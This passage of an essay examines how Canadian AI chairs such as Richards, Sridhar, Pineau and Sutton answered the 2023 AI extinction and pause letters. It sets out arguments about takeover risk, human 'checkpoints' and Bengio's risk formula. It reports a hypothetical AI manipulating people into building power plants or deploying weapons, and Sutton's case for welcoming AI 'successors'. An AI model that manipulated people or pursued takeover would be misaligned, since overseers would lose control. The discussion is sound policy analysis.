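No Vector chair, and no Amii chair besides Sutton, seems to have objected or declined in public. Toronto had critics such as Aidan Gomez and Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, but neither was a chair. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) and *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* (Brownell, 2023) quoted them.

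### Why Richards and Sridhar think extinction unlikely

The fullest objection from any chair appeared in the magazine Noema seven weeks after the extinction statement. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that a "rogue" superintelligent AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity and that treating the possibility as a global priority could do harm. Noema's author page for Guillaume Lajoie dates the essay to 18 July 2023. The table leaves out Lajoie, the fourth author, of the University of Montreal, because the byline describes him only as a core member of Mila, though a byline can omit a title.

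The authors accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. They then reason roughly as follows:

1. When one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. Superior intelligence isn't the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them smarter than plants.
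2. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably see this and want to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip-making and construction.
3. AI cannot hunt people. It could kill large numbers of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons, which would be dangerous even with a fairly stupid AI in charge.
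4. AI's effect on the climate is small so far and remains under human control, since "data centers do not build themselves".
5. Every route to extinction therefore passes through "checkpoints", visible steps at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Full automation would also take a long time, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

The first step is weaker than it looks. The Devonian plants had no hostile plan and no need to hunt, so the example suggests that a new kind of organism can cause mass extinction as a side effect. The authors say they know of no species other than humans that has wiped out a less intelligent one. But humans are also the only precedent for a species far more intelligent than everything around it, so that one case matters a great deal. Rifat reports that Agüera y Arcas went further on a conference panel the same year, saying there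 were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, although his own essay mentions the extinctions that humans have caused.

The argument that AI would depend on people is better, but it doesn't fully support the authors' conclusion. They compare humanity's importance to AI with that of oxygen-producing plants to humanity, but people have driven many plant species extinct. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but no reason to leave them in charge. The authors accept that this protection would end once machines could do the work. Duvenaud's argument about people losing out to AI starts from that point. If he is right, companies might pass the checkpoints even if everyone could see them coming, because each step was profitable.

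The authors also consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend public education and software like that already used against phishing. This is practical advice for today's scams, but it is hard to see why it would stop the superintelligence they assume.

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to locate this kind of disagreement. He asks readers to estimate four conditional probabilities and combine them:

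risk ≈ P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

P_A is the chance that a precondition for catastrophe holds. P_B and P_C are the chances of two separate routes to it, and the middle term is the chance that at least one of them occurs. P_D is the chance that something still prevents the catastrophe. The formula describes a world that does not take the risk seriously early enough. Bengio suggests averaging the result over experts' answers to a poll.

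With invented figures of 0.5 for P_A, 0.1 for P_B, 0.2 for P_C and 0.8 for P_D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2, or about 3%. Much of the checkpoints argument amounts to a higher P_D. If P_D rises to 0.98, the risk falls to about 0.3%. So two people who agree on everything else could still differ by a factor of ten because one is more confident that humans would notice and act in time.

Richards and Sridhar both questioned such forecasts in a September 2023 interview. Sridhar doubted that adding up researchers' guesses yields reliable data. Richards compared it to polling palaeontologists about the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur, which would make the answer look more credible even though none of them knew it. This is a fair warning about averages, but "extremely unlikely" is also an estimate, and much of the essay's conclusion depends on it.

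In the same interview, Richards said he would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider extinction from AI, but he objected to making it a global priority. He thought AI researchers were roughly where climate scientists had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and he would change his priorities if the evidence became as strong as it was for climate change around 2000. Neither he nor Sridhar seems to have announced such a change since.

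### Pineau and the infinite cost

*How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) quotes Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta that year, calling the conversation about AI risk "unhinged". She said that people worried about existential risk had put "an infinite cost on that outcome", which made it impossible to discuss any other outcome rationally.

The Noema essay made the same complaint a month later. It compared the case for prioritizing AI extinction risk with Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of hell makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence may be. If a risk's importance is its probability multiplied by its harm, and the harm is infinite, then a risk with any probability above zero outweighs every other problem. The essay pointed out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an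 impact.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but the extinction statement doesn't depend on that. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, which is worth comparing with a pandemic. At one in a million the figure is 8,000, and most governments would reasonably put other things first. The argument therefore depends on the probability, which Bengio's formula tries to estimate. Counting future generations makes both figures far larger, so the objection has more force against people who do that.

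Richards and colleagues also argue from how researchers behave. They write that anyone who accepted the wager should want to stop all AI research, and that most researchers, who wouldn't, must at some level regard extinction as remote. Krueger, who signed both letters and later became a chair at Mila, gave a House of Commons committee another explanation. He said he had looked for good reasons not to worry and found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He also said that for most of his time in the field the subject was taboo, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If so, their willingness to keep working is weak evidence of what they would have concluded had they thought about the risk.

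Pineau had not changed her mind when University Affairs interviewed her for *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, after she left Meta in 2025. She said that takeover scenarios assume continued exponential growth, which is rare in the physical world, and that there may not be enough energy to sustain it. She saw "no realistic mechanism" that made AI domination the most likely trajectory. But the signatories don't have to believe that it is the most likely one, because most people would want someone to work on a danger that had a 5% chance of happening.

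As an example of caution from her own work, she said her team had decided not to release a text-to-speech model that could copy a voice from a single sample, because they had no reliable way to prevent misuse. They also tested whether models could help someone invent chemical or biological weapons. Bengio is also concerned about misuse, so their disagreement is narrower than the word "unhinged" suggests. Pineau wants developers to measure the risks of existing models, while Bengio wants governments to prepare for future ones.

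In 2023 Pineau and her Meta colleague Yann LeCun accused the people raising the alarm of wanting to influence technology law. Meta also had an interest in those laws, as did the companies whose executives signed the extinction statement. The University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau* lists her in 2026 as chief AI officer at Cohere and still a CIFAR chair.

### Whether extinction crowds out other problems

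The second half of the Noema essay would matter even if the authors were wrong about the probability. It lists harms they consider more pressing: mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, job losses and military misuse. Governments can pass only so many laws and academics have limited time, so a new global priority must take attention from something else.

The Center for AI Safety answers that societies can manage several risks at once. Richards and colleagues had considered this reply and rejected it, partly because some policies conflict. Restricting the open release of models might keep a dangerous AI from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They claim that focusing on extinction may hinder work on known harms, but not vice versa.

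That last claim is doubtful. If attention is limited, time spent on bias or surveillance also takes time away from controlling superintelligence. The authors answer that work on present problems, such as detecting manipulative behaviour, would help with later ones. That is true of some work, but, as they acknowledge, some research on extinction would also help with present harms.

They give examples of how crowding out could happen but do not measure whether it did. Later in 2023, Bengio and three other chairs proposed a spending target that covered both safety and ethical use, so those four, at least, did not see a choice between the two. The conflict over open release is harder to dismiss, because a government cannot both restrict and encourage the open release of the same model.

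### Sutton and the succession to AI

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which of them earn a reward. He told Brownell that Bengio had approached him about the pause letter and that he "wasn't interested at all", so at least one Amii chair was invited to sign it. He supposed that nobody had asked him about the extinction statement because his position was already clear. He would surely have declined, but his absence from that list can't be counted as a refusal.

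He had read books by Tegmark and by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, and found their scenarios implausible. "I do not see an argument," he said. He saw the letters as a deliberate campaign to change which opinions the public finds acceptable, and was "extremely disappointed" in Bengio and Hinton for joining it.

At the 2023 conference, in a session that Hadfield moderated, Sutton questioned whether AI should always share human goals. Rifat reports that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. People with different goals manage to live together, and Sutton thought people and AI could too. He would treat some AI systems (but not self-driving cars) more like citizens than tools, and thought they might eventually be humanity's "successors".

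Two years later he set out a four-step argument in an interview with Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes from this that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. Many people who fear AI would accept all four steps, and Patel did. The fourth step contradicts the Noema essay, which denies that greater intelligence leads naturally to dominance. Richards and Sridhar oppose the extinction statement because they think a takeover is unlikely, while Sutton expects AI to take over in some form and wants people to welcome it.

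The pause letter was meant to change the situation described in the first step of Sutton's argument. If the major governments could agree to halt AI development, succession would not be inevitable. Six months passed without a pause, which is some evidence for Sutton's view, but countries have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before without agreeing on how to run the world.

Patel pressed Sutton on the point that inevitable changes can still be bad. Future people might be Nazis, Patel said, and nobody would be comfortable handing them power just because they were human. He suggested giving AI sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values, but he accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because extinction would be about as involuntary as a change can be, and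 people would need some way to refuse succession for it to be voluntary. Sutton also accepted that some outcomes could be bad, but said he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad".

He was less guarded in his lectures that year, though his view had hardly changed since 2023. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in Singapore that advanced AI would be an "unalloyed good" and that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". In September he said in Shanghai that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

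Sutton's worry about control has some basis, since the pause letter called for a government moratorium as a fallback. Bengio also fears concentrated power, but he expects a few companies or countries to gain it through AI itself, while Sutton expects authorities to gain it by regulating AI.

Andrew Barto, whom Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025) calls Sutton's long-time collaborator, signed both letters. The finance site COINTURK FINANCE quotes Barto as saying that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards "is not good engineering practice", and Sutton as saying that "doomers are out of line". The two men shared the Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, so a difference in technical knowledge can hardly explain their disagreement.

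### The letter to Parliament

In April 2023, between the two risk letters, Mila circulated a letter urging Parliament to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems to reduce harm and biased output. *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported 78 signatories, while IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* reported 75.

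Bengio is the only chair either outlet names. Hemmadi mentions several professors from the University of Alberta, which has no known signatories on either risk letter. Unless they signed the pause letter later, these professors supported a law on AI but signed neither letter. Some of them may well have been chairs, since most of Amii's chairs worked at that university.

Firmer evidence comes from outside the program. Nicole Janssen of AltaML signed the AIDA letter in April, and Snyder reports that she found the extinction statement "outlandish" in June. Among the chairs, Richards and Sridhar are the clearest examples of non-signatories who wanted regulation. In their essay, they call for rules against inappropriate deployment and for more transparency.

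The AIDA letter is also relevant to their fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, shared news reports about the pause letter and Bengio's concerns while calling on MPs to pass the bill. He used a warning about future AI to promote a law that dealt largely with existing problems. This is only one case, and it provides little evidence about research funding or other governments' priorities.

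Signatures on the AIDA letter also reflected more than opinion. In an email that Hemmadi obtained, a Mila executive told potential signatories that the minister had "solicited the support" of his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. The email listed Hinton as a signatory, but he withdrew before publication.

People could also refuse to sign because they wanted a better law. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said regulation was urgently needed but told IT World Canada that the bill asked Parliament "to sign a blank cheque", since the government would define "high-impact" later. Her colleague Geist (2023) argued in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill* for scrapping it and starting again with a proper consultation. He counted at most 43 sitting days before the summer, too few to review a package that also contained two privacy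 bills. AIDA never became law. In September 2024, Bengio had said it was "probably not going to go through", as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’*.
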